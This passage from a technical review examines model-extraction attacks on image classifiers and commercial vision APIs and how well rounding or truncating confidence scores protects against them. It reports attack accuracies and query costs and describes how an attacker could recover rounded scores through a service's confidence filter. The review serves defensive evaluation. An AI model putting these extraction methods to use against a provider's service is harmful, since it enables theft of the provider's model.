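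With synthetic images, the partial Bayes attack raised surrogate accuracy under rounding from 44.92% to 54.78% on Caltech256 and from 10.72% to 15.55% on the birds. The rounded bird scores had, strangely, been less useful than labels alone, and the attack eliminated that disadvantage. These surrogates were still far worse than those trained on natural images.

### How much help the strongest attack had

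A real attacker could not carry out the partial Bayes attack as Tang and colleagues tested it, because they built the lookup table from the target's true, unrounded scores, which the attack is supposed to estimate. They sampled 20 vectors around the true scores for each of the 50,000 query images.

They defend the procedure on two grounds. First, the attacker does not know which vector belongs to which image, so cannot simply train on the true scores. Second, they deliberately spread the samples out to represent an attacker who does not know the scores exactly.

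However, the samples were not very spread out. They came from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of generating random vectors that sum to 1, with its precision $s$ set to eight times the number of classes. A score with true value $m$ then has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{m(1-m)}{s+1}}.$$

For Caltech256, $s$ is 2,048, so samples of a 0.30 score typically differ from it by only 0.01, a tenth of the rounding step. For CIFAR10, $s$ is 80, and the typical difference is 0.05.

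The rounded answer can also reveal which vector belongs to an image. Suppose the target is undecided about a photograph and returns unusual scores, such as 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 for three classes. If no other image among the 50,000 gets the same answer, the matches in the table come mostly from the 20 samples around that image's true scores. Their average can be much closer to the true scores than any estimate an attacker could calculate from the rounded answer alone. Confident answers identify an image less well, because many images of the same class may all round to a single 1.0.

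The attack is therefore closer to an upper limit on what correction can recover than to a practical threat, at least for the targets with many classes. On CIFAR10, it did slightly worse than the attack without correction. Tang and colleagues attribute such exceptions to their table containing only a limited sample of the possible vectors.

Leaving out both attacks that used samples near the true scores makes rounding look considerably better:

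| Attacks compared | Caltech256 | CUB200 | CIFAR100 | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction at any level of access | 33% | 36% | 23% | 11% |
| Best attack at each level | 17% | 28% | 24% | 29% |
| Best attack that did not use the true scores | 48% | 45% | 26% | 29% |

The last row is higher than the first on Caltech256 and CUB200. This is because altered copies help an attacker who has only labels, which narrows the gap, while no practical correction helps an attacker who has rounded scores.

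But the last row probably overstates the protection, because Tang and colleagues didn't test two other ways an attacker could handle rounding. The attacker could first train a surrogate on the rounded scores, then use its unrounded scores to build a better table than the one from D-DAE's shadow models. Even without correction, such a surrogate reached 79.53% on Caltech256, and its scores should resemble the target's much more closely than those of unrelated models do. The attacker could correct the target's answers with the new table, train again, and repeat. Alternatively, the attacker could skip estimating the unrounded scores and penalise the surrogate only when its scores would round to something other than the answer received.

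The number of queries also matters. The attacker who averaged over altered copies used three per image, and so apparently sent 150,000 queries while the others sent 50,000. The best label-only results all depend on those extra queries. If attackers are limited to one query per image, the best label-only results are 73.23% on Caltech256 and 49.10% on the birds. Against the partial Bayes attack, rounding then keeps 13% of the gap on Caltech256 and 22% on the birds. The share on Caltech256 thus ranges from 13% to 48%, depending on what attackers know and how many queries they can send.

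Even these figures may be less precise than they look. Tang and colleagues give one result per setting and don't report how much results vary between training runs. In Cheng and colleagues' tests of undefended targets, which used synthetic queries, the standard deviation over five runs was between 0.8 and 2.8 points. Runs with pretrained networks and natural photographs probably vary less, but a loss of 1.24 points on Caltech256 is small enough that chance could still matter. The 29% on CIFAR10 is a share of a gap of only 1.7 points, so it amounts to about 0.5 points.

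The targets' training may also have affected the results. Tang and colleagues trained all the targets with outlier exposure because one of the other defences in the comparison required it. In this method, a classifier also trains on images from outside its task and learns to give every class the same score on them. These images were indoor scenes for the two targets with many classes and house numbers for the CIFAR targets. Many of the attacker's photographs also fell outside the target's task, so the target may have given them flatter scores than an ordinary classifier would. Rounding would then erase more of each answer, but the erased scores might have contained less information. It is hard to say which effect would be larger.

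### Why fixed rounding leaves so much information

Tang and colleagues treat both rounding and label-only access as quantization, which replaces many possible values with a smaller set. Label-only access has one possible answer per class, or 256 for Caltech256. Rounding has vastly more, because it treats each score separately. Counting only answers that sum to exactly 1, the number of ways to share ten tenths among 256 classes is

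$$\binom{265}{10} \approx 4\times 10^{17}.$$

With ten classes, there are 92,378 possible answers whose scores are in tenths and sum to one. The target will never return most of them, but those it does return still distinguish many images that would get the same label. The attacker's remaining uncertainty in the inequality above is therefore too small to prevent copying.

The same argument explains why rounding did relatively well beside some more elaborate defences. The table shows surrogate accuracy with natural images for every defence in the comparison:

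| Defence | Caltech256, no correction | Caltech256, best attack | CUB200, no correction | CUB200, best attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.00% | 83.00% | 71.28% | 71.28% |
| Reverse sigmoid | 76.92% | 82.81% | 57.71% | 71.35% |
| Maximizing angular deviation | 66.20% | 82.80% | 49.90% | 71.16% |
| Adaptive misinformation | 76.22% | 82.78% | 52.09% | 71.61% |
| Rounding to one decimal | 79.53% | 81.76% | 63.27% | 66.33% |
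| ModelGuard-W | 56.02% | 80.83% | 32.14% | 67.69% |
| ModelGuard-S | 71.72% | 75.17% | 52.97% | 55.56% |
| Labels only | 72.47% | 75.81% | 49.10% | 53.33% |

Reverse sigmoid distorts the scores with a fixed formula. Maximizing angular deviation changes them in ways that should send the surrogate's training in the wrong direction, and adaptive misinformation gives misleading answers to unfamiliar images. ModelGuard-W, one of two defences that Tang and colleagues propose, makes the scores as misleading as possible within a limit on the total change.

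Rounding was the weakest of the defences on both targets against an attacker who made no correction, but against the best attack it was stronger than the first three on both targets and stronger than ModelGuard-W on the birds. An attacker who knows how a defence changes the scores can largely undo the change, but rounding turns many different score vectors into the same answer, and the attacker can't tell which one the target computed. The partial Bayes attack had unrealistic help, which makes all these defences look weaker than they are. But even D-DAE, which did not have that help, raised the result against maximizing angular deviation from 66.20% to 80.16% on Caltech256.

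ModelGuard-S, the second of Tang and colleagues' defences, is also a form of quantization, but it forms its groups as queries arrive. For each class, it keeps a list of score vectors it has already returned. For a new input, it searches the predicted class's list and returns the first vector whose total absolute difference from the true scores is within a set limit. If no vector is close enough, it returns the true scores and adds them to the list.

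Suppose the limit on the total difference is 1.0, the list for the predicted class contains [0.60, 0.30, 0.10], and the target computes [0.90, 0.07, 0.03]. The total difference is 0.60, which is within the limit, so the service returns [0.60, 0.30, 0.10]. Attackers and paying customers alike see the same scores for a confident prediction and a doubtful one.

The service must return the first suitable vector rather than the nearest, because it may later add a nearer one to the list, which would change its answer to a repeated query. Tang and colleagues tested a version that returned the nearest vector. When they sent the same 50,000 images to the Caltech256 target a second time, 2,335 answers had changed. Averaging the old and new answers for those images reduced the average error in the estimated scores from 0.300 to 0.193.

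With the limit at 1.0, the best attack on ModelGuard-S reached 75.17% on Caltech256, against 81.76% for rounding. The largest distortion was 1.00 for both, so Tang and colleagues present their defence as the better choice at the same level of distortion. But the average distortion can still differ. Rounding reaches 1.00 only when it turns every score into zero. In the example above, it would return [0.9, 0.1, 0.0], a distortion of 0.06, whereas ModelGuard-S causes 0.60. Typical customers would probably find their scores much less accurate under ModelGuard-S.

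The 75.17% also slightly understates the strongest available attack. ModelGuard-S never changes the predicted class, so an attacker could ignore the scores, average the labels returned for altered copies of each image, and get 75.81%. Using that figure, ModelGuard-S protected the Caltech256 target about as well as withholding the scores, and on the birds it closed 88% of the gap.

### A second set of measurements

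*QUEEN* repeated the test later in 2024 with newly trained targets and nearly the same design. It used the same four data sets, 50,000 natural images, matching architectures and outlier exposure. In each pair of accuracies in the table, the first is for the attack without correction and the second is for the best attack. When the service returned full scores, no attack beat the one without correction.

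| Target | Full scores | One decimal | Labels only | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | 83.57% | 78.81%, 82.43% | 72.98%, 76.04% | 45%, 15% |
| CUB200 | 80.79% | 79.91%, 80.31% | 73.11%, 76.51% | 11%, 11% |
| CIFAR100 | 66.74% | 62.91%, 66.18% | 54.47%, 61.43% | 31%, 11% |
| CIFAR10 | 87.42% | 86.77%, 87.45% | 83.78%, 85.24% | 18%, −1% |

The Caltech256 results are close to those of Tang and colleagues. Rounding visibly affects a simple attacker, but most of the effect disappears against the partial Bayes attack. *QUEEN* took that attack from their paper, so the attacker in its tests presumably has the same unrealistic advantage against rounding.

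*QUEEN*'s bird results don't match those from the earlier test by Tang and colleagues. With full scores, the surrogate reached 80.79% in *QUEEN* and 71.28% in the earlier test, although the two targets were almost equally accurate. With synthetic images, *QUEEN* reports 64.23% for full scores and 30.66% for labels alone, while Tang and colleagues reported 28.48% and 11.48%. *QUEEN*'s figures are much closer to the 63.16% and 29.86% that Tang and colleagues reported for a different data set, Caltech256. *QUEEN* doesn't explain this similarity, and its bird results are a poor basis for judging how well rounding protects a bird classifier.

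Some of its other results show how large the unexplained variation can be. On CIFAR100, averaging over altered copies gave 66.18% with rounded scores but 64.27% with full scores. Rounding should not help the attacker, so a difference of about two points can evidently arise for other reasons. That is more than rounding lowered the best attack's result on any of the four targets. On CIFAR10, the same method reached only 65.43% with full scores, while Tang and colleagues got 87.86%.

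*QUEEN* does not test whether adaptive grouping beats rounding. Its ModelGuard column refers to ModelGuard-W, which it describes as better than ModelGuard-S in most cases. In Tang and colleagues' tests, that holds for the simple attacks but not for the best attacks.

*BESA* (2025) extends detection and recovery to encoders, which are networks that turn an input into a list of features for other programs to use. It tests the attack against rounding, top-k truncation and added noise. An encoder's features need not be positive or sum to 1, so an attacker can't correct them in quite the same way as class scores.

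## Measurements on commercial image services since 2016

In most of the image-classifier tests so far, researchers trained the target themselves, so they knew its architecture and training data and could compare full scores with restricted ones. On a commercial service, they see only what a customer sees. They can make the scores coarser but can't restore digits or classes that the provider left out, so "full scores" means whatever the service returns. They also pay for every query, and the provider may replace the model during an experiment.

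### Copies for a few dollars

Orekondy and colleagues also tried their attack on a commercial service, which they don't name, that took a photograph and returned facial characteristics with a confidence score for each. The service returned nothing useful for pictures without a face, so they used two collections of faces instead of arbitrary photographs. One had 220,000 images, and the other had 98,000 that they had cropped from general photographs.

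After up to 30,000 queries, which cost about $30, the surrogates reached 76% to 82% of the service's accuracy. A small network did about as well as a much larger one. The researchers had no access to the provider's test data, so they used the service's own answers for about 5,000 images from each collection as test labels, after screening them by hand. This may overstate the service's accuracy, because any mistakes the screening missed count as correct. They did not repeat the attack with rounded or truncated scores.

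*CloudLeak* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2020) attacked five companies' services with far fewer queries. The attacker starts with a surrogate, which is a network already trained on a related task, and a small set of suitable images. The attacker alters each image slightly until the surrogate is nearly undecided between two classes, sends the altered image to the service, and retrains the surrogate's last layers on the answers. Because these images lie near the surrogate's decision boundary, they should reveal more about the service's boundary than random images do.

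The table shows accuracy at the largest query budget in each of the main results. The altered images come from FeatureFool, a method Yu and colleagues propose. It changes an image so that the network's internal description of it resembles that of an image from another class.

| Service and task | Queries | Cost | Target | Surrogate, random images | Surrogate, altered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
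| Microsoft, traffic signs | 2,150 | $2.15 | 77.93% | 70.03% | 76.05% |
| Microsoft, flowers | 2,550 | $7.65 | 90.69% | 79.22% | 88.14% |
| Clarifai, offensive images | 1,500 | $1.80 | 92.10% | 76.10% | 91.60% |
| Face++, emotions | 2,000 | $1.00 | 72.10% | 58.10% | 70.76% |
| Google, flowers | 2,550 | not given | 89.22% | 60.10% | 88.14% |
| IBM, faces of 83 people | 3,320 | not given | 84.94% | not given | 83.73% |

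Only the Clarifai and Face++ targets were the companies' own models. Yu and colleagues trained the other four by uploading labeled images to the services, as a customer would. They then attacked these four models without using their knowledge of the training data.

*CloudLeak* does not test rounding or truncation. Yu and colleagues describe the service's answers as labels or confidence scores but don't make clear which they used to train the surrogates. The attacker needs only the surrogate's scores to alter the images, so restricting the target's scores would affect the retraining but not directly the choice of queries. Clarifai's service has just two classes, so top-k truncation would hide nothing if the scores sum to 1.

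Altered images may be less useful than these results suggest. Liang, Li and Pang tried two of the other alteration methods from *CloudLeak* on emotion classifiers in *Model Extraction Attacks Revisited* (2023). After 2,048 queries to Face++, agreement on one set of images was 67.79% with unaltered images and 47.51% with either method. Yu and colleagues had found that one of these methods raised accuracy on Face++ from 58.10% to 71.19%, but they used a different set of faces. Liang and colleagues' results on Amazon's service were mixed.

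(Liang and colleagues also cite *CloudLeak* as reporting 81% agreement on Face++. That figure is actually the surrogate's accuracy divided by the target's, 58.10/72.10.)

### Replacing scores with midpoints

*Model Extraction Attacks Revisited* contains a rare test of coarse scores on commercial services. Liang and colleagues studied services from Amazon, Microsoft, Face++ and Google that recognise emotions in faces. Amazon, Microsoft and Face++ returned an exact score for every emotion, while Google rated each emotion with one of five phrases, from "very unlikely" to "very likely". Liang and colleagues asked whether answers this coarse would protect the other three services from copying.

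The measurements used four collections of face images. KDEF contains posed, exaggerated expressions, RAFDB contains varied photographs from the internet, EXPW shows people at social events, and FER+ consists of small black-and-white images. The attacker sent 80% of a collection to the service and trained a surrogate on the answers, usually from random starting weights. This took about 27,000 queries for EXPW, 12,000 for RAFDB, and 3,000 each for FER+ and KDEF. The measure of success was the surrogate's agreement with the service on the remaining 20%.

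To imitate Google's output, they divided the possible scores into intervals and replaced each score with the midpoint of its interval. Any score from 0.5 up to 0.7 became 0.6, so the error can be as large as 0.1, twice the maximum for rounding to one decimal.

The paper doesn't list the other intervals. Suppose the edges are at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and a service gives a face 0.62 for happy, 0.31 for neutral, 0.04 for surprised and 0.0075 for each of four other emotions. The midpoints are 0.6 for happy, 0.4 for neutral and 0.05 for each of the rest. The attacker can no longer tell that the face looked more surprised than angry, but can still tell that neutral was clearly second. The midpoints add up to 1.25, so a surrogate trained on them would learn to give the face 0.48 for happy and 0.32 for neutral. As with rounding, the two leading classes can also tie. With these edges, scores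 of 0.45 and 0.35 both become 0.4.

The table shows agreement when the attacker received exact scores, and how many percentage points it changed when the attacker received midpoints instead. Liang and colleagues write the changes as percentages, but they calculate other differences in agreement by subtraction, so these are almost certainly percentage points too.

| Images | Amazon, exact scores | Change with midpoints | Face++, exact scores | Change with midpoints |
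|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDEF | 77.78% | −1.54 | 73.61% | +0.43 |
| RAFDB | 63.53% | −2.76 | 66.76% | −0.76 |
| EXPW | 71.09% | −1.98 | 68.40% | +0.31 |
| FER+ | 63.20% | −0.45 | 64.29% | −0.98 |

Midpoints lowered agreement by an average of 1.68 points on Amazon's service and 0.25 on Face++. Liang and colleagues conclude that coarse scores weaken the attack slightly but are not a sufficient defence.

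That conclusion seems right for these services, but the test doesn't show how much of the scores' value remained, because Liang and colleagues did not train surrogates on labels alone. With only seven or eight classes, the gap between surrogates trained on labels and those trained on full scores may have been small. On the ten-class CIFAR10 target of Tang and colleagues, withholding the scores lowered a simple attacker's result by 3.8 points. If the gap on Amazon's service was similar, midpoints closed almost half of it. The provider would still have gained very little, because even withholding the scores would have left the attacker with a useful surrogate.

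The largest loss looks more substantial when measured in extra queries. In another of Liang and colleagues' experiments on Amazon's service with RAFDB, exact scores gave 59.41% agreement after 4,096 queries and 61.08% after 6,144. With midpoints, about 12,200 queries gave roughly 60.8%. Reaching that level with exact scores would have taken about 5,700 queries, so midpoints roughly doubled the number required. At the $1 to $2 per 1,000 queries that image services charged when Orekondy and colleagues ran their attack, the extra queries would have cost about $7 to $13. On FER+, the same calculation gives an increase in queries of only about 5%.

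An attacker could gain more by improving the attack than they lost to the midpoints. On Amazon's service with FER+, also training the surrogate on faces that the attacker had not sent to the service added 2.7 to 8.3 points, depending on the budget. The choice of optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the surrogate's weights, could matter about as much. On Amazon's service with RAFDB, agreement was 64.15% with one common optimizer and 56.06% with another, a difference about three times as large as the loss from the midpoints on the same images.

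Not knowing the target's architecture hindered copying only slightly. Among four surrogates of different sizes from the same family, agreement varied by less than 0.6 points on Amazon's service and less than 0.2 on Face++. Surrogates from different families also did about equally well, except for the 2012 design AlexNet. The choice of images mattered much more. A surrogate trained on KDEF's posed faces agreed with Amazon's service on 77.78% of other KDEF faces but on only 33% to 37% of faces from the other three collections. The midpoint results used test images from the same collection as the queries, so they don't show how coarse scores affect a surrogate on unfamiliar faces.

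The changes on Face++ were all less than a point, two of them in the attacker's favour, and may be due to chance. The paper gives a margin of at most 0.18 points for each change, but its results vary much more between experiments. With 2,048 RAFDB queries to Amazon's service, what appears to be the same plain attack reached 57.07% in one experiment and 45.94% in another. On Face++ with FER+, it reached 72.61% with 1,024 queries but 64.29% with about 3,000. Differences in settings that the paper doesn't explain could account for these gaps, and the settings may have been more alike between the runs with exact scores and those with midpoints. Still, these changes are weak evidence that midpoints had any effect on Face++.

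### When the service changes

Liang and colleagues also studied how vulnerable the services were between 2020 and 2022, using HAPI, an archive of about 1.76 million queries to commercial services and the answers. HAPI records only the top class and its score for each answer, so their attacker had the same information as one facing top-1 truncation. They divided the remaining probability equally among the other classes. They did not compare the results with those from full scores on the same dates, so the study doesn't measure the effect of truncation.

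The table compares answers to the same inputs in two successive years and shows how much a result can change when a provider updates its model.

| Service and inputs | Years | Same label in both years | Average change in confidence | Change in surrogate's agreement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, FER+ | 2020–2021 | 96.07% | 0.017 | +5.93 |
| Microsoft, RAFDB | 2020–2021 | 99.76% | 0.002 | +1.10 |
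| Microsoft, EXPW | 2020–2021 | 99.44% | 0.006 | +0.38 |
| Amazon, film reviews | 2020–2021 | 83.20% | 0.168 | −2.43 |
| Amazon, film reviews | 2021–2022 | 99.41% | 0.007 | −0.20 |

Microsoft's service became noticeably easier to copy on the FER+ dataset in 2021. Its accuracy on FER+ also rose by about 3 points, and Liang and colleagues think an update had made the model better suited to that dataset. They found no clear sign that any of the services had strengthened its defences.

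The 5.93-point change is more than twice the largest effect of using midpoints. A researcher who collected exact scores one year and coarse scores the next could easily mistake the effect of a model update for that of a restriction. Liang and colleagues probably avoided this problem in the midpoint test by coarsening answers they had already collected.

Updates can also make a surrogate obsolete. Even a perfect copy of Amazon's 2020 sentiment classifier would have agreed with the 2021 version on only 83.20% of the film reviews. An attacker who needed a faithful replica to plan further attacks would have had to copy the service again. But the service's accuracy changed by only about one point, so a thief who only wanted a good classifier would have had little reason to replace the old copy.

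Researchers can't repeat some of these tests. Microsoft withdrew its emotion classifier because of concerns that people could misuse it to stereotype or discriminate, so Liang and colleagues have no Microsoft results for KDEF. Google shut down its Prediction API in 2018, and Amazon no longer accepts new users for Amazon Machine Learning, which Tramèr and colleagues attacked in 2016.

### What Google and Amazon return in 2026

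Google's image service, Cloud Vision, still rates the likelihood of emotions in words. Its documentation lists five levels, plus "unknown". Liang and colleagues thought this looked like an attempt to obscure the model's confidence, but according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Vision V1 API*, last updated in June 2026, the levels are meant to give customers "highly stable results across model upgrades".

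The rest of the response also gives little sign that Google is hiding precise scores. A sample in Google Cloud's *detecting faces* rates joy "very likely" and sorrow "very unlikely", but gives a confidence of 0.9310801 that the picture contains a face. Coarse emotion levels would not hinder someone copying the face detector.

Cloud Vision can also label the general contents of a picture. Pixelbin, a company that offers access to the service, gives a sample response on its page *Google Vision DetectLabels*. The scores have seven or eight decimals, such as 0.9838786 for "hair" and 0.98373497 for "face". Google lets the customer choose the top-k setting, which is the maximum number of results returned.

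Amazon's current image service, Rekognition, gives its scores as percentages. The examples in its *DetectLabels* documentation include 98.4629 for "lighthouse", 79.2097 for "rock" and 75.061 for "sea". A response can contain up to 1,000 labels. By default, the service omits any label with a confidence below 55%, but the caller can set this minimum anywhere from 0 to 100%. Amazon offers a similar filter for classifiers that customers train themselves.

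A fixed minimum of 55% would severely restrict an ordinary classifier whose scores sum to 1. At most one class could pass, and images the classifier was unsure about would get no answer. For example, Orekondy and colleagues' target would have returned nothing for the photograph it gave a score of 0.28 for "Buddha". On Rekognition, several labels can pass because each has its own score, and an attacker can set the minimum to 0.

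A filter like this could also undermine rounding. Suppose a provider rounds the scores it returns to the nearest 10% but still applies the caller's minimum to the unrounded scores. An attacker who sees a score of 90% knows that the true score is between 85% and 95%. Sending the same image again with a minimum of 90% reveals which half of that range it is in, because the service omits the label if its score is below the minimum. Seven queries that each halve the range in this way narrow it to less than 0.1 percentage points. The attacker pays for eight queries per image instead of one, but could do this only for the most informative images.

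The tests of rounding and truncation on image classifiers described so far used targets that choose a single class, so their percentages may not carry over to these services, which score each label separately. The lighthouse, rock and sea scores add up to about 253%, so an attacker can't calculate a missing score by subtracting the others from 100%. But rounding to one decimal is less likely to erase everything, because the scores don't have to share a fixed total. A picture of a busy street can score highly for cars, people and buildings at once.

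Rekognition's response includes the version number of the labeling model, and Google lets callers choose between a "stable" model and the "latest" one. An attacker, or a researcher testing a restriction, can use Rekognition's version number to check that the model wasn't updated while they were collecting answers.

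## Choosing a setting and testing it before release

A provider that restricts scores usually restricts them for every customer, including those with no interest in copying the model. Rounding and top-k truncation hurt different customers, depending on how they use the scores.

### What honest customers do with scores

Many customers compare the score with a threshold. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) describes this as filtering, in which a program accepts the classifier's prediction if its confidence reaches the threshold and otherwise sets it aside. A person might then check those cases.

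Suppose a bank blocks card payments with a fraud score of at least 0.985. If the service rounds scores to three decimals, a returned 0.985 could be any score from 0.9845 up to 0.9855, so the bank blocks a few payments that fall just short of its threshold. At two decimals, the threshold happens to lie where rounding switches from 0.98 to 0.99, so the bank can block everything that returns 0.99 or more and make the same decisions as with full scores. A bank that wanted a threshold of 0.980 would have to use 0.975 or 0.985 instead. At one decimal, every score from 0.95 up becomes 1.0, so 0.95 is the strictest possible threshold. If 300 payments a day score at least 0.985 and another 900 score between 0.95 and 0.985, the bank must block 1,200 payments instead of 300.

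Top-k truncation would not affect this bank, as long as the service returns the top score unchanged. It would affect a doctor whose skin-lesion classifier ranks melanoma fourth, with a score of 0.04. The doctor would want to see that score, but top-3 truncation would hide it. Rounding to two decimals would preserve it.

Other customers rank cases. An insurer with time to review 200 claims a day might pick the 200 with the highest scores, but if rounding leaves 1,200 claims tied at 1.0, it has to pick among them at random. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* measured a similar effect by computing top scores with 16-bit and 64-bit numbers. Just below 1, neighbouring 16-bit numbers are about 0.0005 apart, so the effect there should resemble rounding slightly more finely than to three decimals. The table shows AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction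 scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counted as half.

| Classifier | Images | Accuracy | AUROC, 64-bit | AUROC, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | CIFAR10 | 94.35% | 93.73% | 91.98% |
| Convolutional network | CIFAR100 | 73.26% | 87.29% | 86.38% |
| Vision transformer | CIFAR10 | 98.76% | 94.90% | 69.30% |
| Vision transformer | CIFAR100 | 91.62% | 90.29% | 79.29% |

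The vision transformers, a newer kind of network, were more accurate, but rounding degraded their scores much more. So many of their scores were probably close to 1 that rounding gave a large share of the right and wrong predictions the same score. Customers of the best classifiers may therefore lose the most from rounding, at least if they use scores to look for mistakes.

Scores also help customers notice inputs unlike the classifier's training data. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) collects published results for CIFAR10 classifiers in which the top score alone separated familiar from unfamiliar images with an AUROC between 77.6% and 96.0%. Rounding would create ties among these scores too.

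Some customers combine several services. *FrugalML* (2020) presents software that uses one service's quality score to decide whether to pay to query another. It matched the accuracy of the best single service at up to 90% lower cost. Coarser scores leave fewer possible cut-offs for that decision. They cause a worse problem for a customer who multiplies the scores of two classifiers, because a 0.04 that rounds to 0.0 rules out that class whatever the other classifier returns.

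### Distortion and calibration

Papers on defences often measure the cost to customers as L1 distortion, the sum of the absolute changes to an answer's scores:

$$d = \sum_i |\hat p_i - p_i|$$

Here $p_i$ is the original score for class $i$ and $\hat p_i$ is the returned score. If both vectors sum to 1, the distortion cannot exceed 2.

One-decimal rounding can never cause a distortion above 1.0. A score below 0.05 becomes zero, so it changes by its own value, and any other score changes by at most 0.05. No score therefore changes by more than its own value, and the values sum to 1. With $C$ classes and $k$ decimals, the distortion is also at most $C$ times half a unit in the last place, which gives

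$$d \le \min\left(1, \frac{C}{2\cdot 10^k}\right).$$

For label-only access, the distortion is $2(1-p_{\max})$, where $p_{\max}$ is the top score, as *Posterior Refinement* (2026) shows in a paper on text generation. The top score rises by $1-p_{\max}$ to reach 1, and the others lose the same total. The top score is at least $1/C$, which sets the limits in the last column:

| Classes | One decimal | Two decimals | Three decimals | Labels only |
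|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 1.80 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 1.98 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 1.99 |

In the ModelGuard tests, one-decimal rounding and label-only access both reached these limits on the 256-class target. Label-only access can do so only if the target gave some image almost the same score for every class, so the maximum distortion is a poor guide to what ordinary customers experience. For an answer with a top score of 0.994, the median that Ullah and Khojasteh found on CIFAR100, even label-only access causes a distortion of just 0.012. A provider should look at the average distortion and the worst few percent of answers to real customers.

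Top-k truncation causes a distortion equal to the sum of the missing scores, or twice that if the service rescales the scores it returns. In the husky example, the top two scores sum to 0.85, so the distortion is 0.15 without rescaling and 0.30 with it.

L1 distortion treats all changes of the same size alike, which doesn't suit the bank in the fraud example. Changing a fraud score from 0.95 to 0.999 lowers the implied chance that the payment is honest from 5% to 0.1%, but adds only 0.098 to the distortion.

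These percentages assume that the scores are calibrated, meaning they match how often the classifier is right. If a calibrated classifier makes 100 predictions with a score of 0.8, about 80 should be correct (*Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection*, 2023). The usual measure is the expected calibration error, which is the difference between average score and accuracy in each group of similarly scored predictions, averaged across groups with more weight on larger ones.

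The published results of the rounding tests described earlier don't include calibration, but the possible effect of rounding can be calculated. If predictions are grouped by returned score, rounding to one decimal shifts each group's average score by at most 0.05, so it can raise the calibration error by at most 0.05. At two decimals the limit is 0.005. The shifts partly cancel if scores are spread evenly, but not if they bunch up near 1. For example, a classifier that scores every prediction 0.97 and is right 97% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but rounding to one decimal raises every score to 1.0 even though 3% of the predictions are wrong.

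Well-calibrated scores aren't necessarily useful. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) points out that a two-class classifier that always returns 0.5 is perfectly calibrated if the classes are equally common. Badly calibrated scores can still be useful to a customer who knows how to read them. *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (2026) describes a text classifier whose scores were mostly between 0.15 and 0.65, although it was right over 90% of the time. Rounding those scores to one decimal would leave the customer only about five values to choose a threshold from.

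Rounding increases average squared error very little. If a calibrated score moves by $\delta$, its expected squared error rises by exactly $\delta^2$, which is at most 0.0025 when rounding to one decimal. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) similarly finds that its method of grouping scores increases squared error by an amount that shrinks as the number of groups grows.

Studies of human forecasters have found a real but small loss from rounding. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) examined 888,328 geopolitical forecasts and found that replacing numbers with coarser categories consistently reduced accuracy. *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* (Lewis, 2023) puts the loss for typical forecasters at about 1% of their squared-error score when rounding leaves seven categories. This average can hide a large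 loss for customers like the bank, who care only about scores near one threshold.

### The test, in order

A provider can test a restriction on its own model before any customer sees it.

1. Decide what a copy would be used for and how many queries would make copying pointless. For a thief, this is the point where queries cost more than labelling images by hand. The attacker's own images matter a great deal here. Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, found that access to images like the target's training data affected success more than the method of choosing queries. An attacker who lacks such images may save little by copying. Someone who wants a replica for planning evasion can't substitute hand-labelled images, so the provider has to set that budget by what evasion would be worth.

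2. Run the same attack with full scores, with the proposed setting and with labels only. Keep the images, architecture, starting weights and training settings the same. The provider can record the full scores once and derive the other answers from them, unless the attacker uses earlier answers to choose later queries. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, matched conditions in this way for attacks on language models, because a better model or data set can otherwise make an attack look stronger than it is.

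3. Use several query budgets and repeat each run. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, used five budgets between 1,000 and 45,000. If results vary between runs with a standard deviation $s$, and the provider averages $n$ runs per setting, the difference between two settings has a standard error of $s\sqrt{2/n}$.

4. Add attackers who know the setting. Against truncation, they can treat the missing classes as a group. Against rounding, they can penalise the surrogate only when its scores would round to a different answer. They should also be free to improve the attacks on full scores and on labels. Liu and colleagues found that how well a defence worked varied with the attack, so the provider should try several attacks and keep the best result for each setting.

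5. Report surrogate accuracy, agreement and query cost. It helps to report agreement separately for inputs that the target got right and wrong. Oliynyk and colleagues found that surrogates reproduced a target's correct predictions much better than its mistakes, so an overall figure can look high even if the surrogate has learned few of the target's peculiarities.

6. Compute the share of the gap closed from the best results.

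7. Apply the setting to recorded answers and count how many of the customers' decisions would change.

### A worked example with invented numbers

The figures in this example are invented. A service sorts product photographs into 100 categories and charges $2 per 1,000 queries. Its provider is choosing between rounding all scores to two decimals and returning only the top three at full precision. The provider considers a copy useful to a competitor if it reaches at least 74% accuracy. A competitor who already has photographs could instead pay people $2,000 to label 40,000 of them and train an equally good classifier. Since $2,000 buys a million queries, a restriction would have to raise the number of queries needed above a million to make copying more expensive than labelling.

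The provider runs each attack five times per setting and gets these average accuracies:

| Attack | Queries | Full scores | Two decimals | Top-3 | Labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5,000 | 62.0% | 61.0% | 58.0% | 50.0% |
| Plain | 20,000 | 72.0% | 71.2% | 69.0% | 63.0% |
| Plain | 80,000 | 78.0% | 77.6% | 76.5% | 73.0% |
| Best | 5,000 | 65.0% | 61.5% | 63.5% | 52.0% |
| Best | 20,000 | 74.0% | 71.5% | 73.0% | 64.0% |
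| Best | 80,000 | 79.0% | 77.7% | 78.5% | 74.0% |

Against the plain attack with 20,000 queries, returning only the top three scores closes (72 − 69)/(72 − 63) = 33% of the gap, while rounding to two decimals closes 9%. Against the best attack, rounding does better, closing (74 − 71.5)/(74 − 64) = 25% of the gap compared with 10% for the top three scores. This attacker flattens the target's very peaked scores before training, which still works on three precise scores but not on scores rounded to two decimals.

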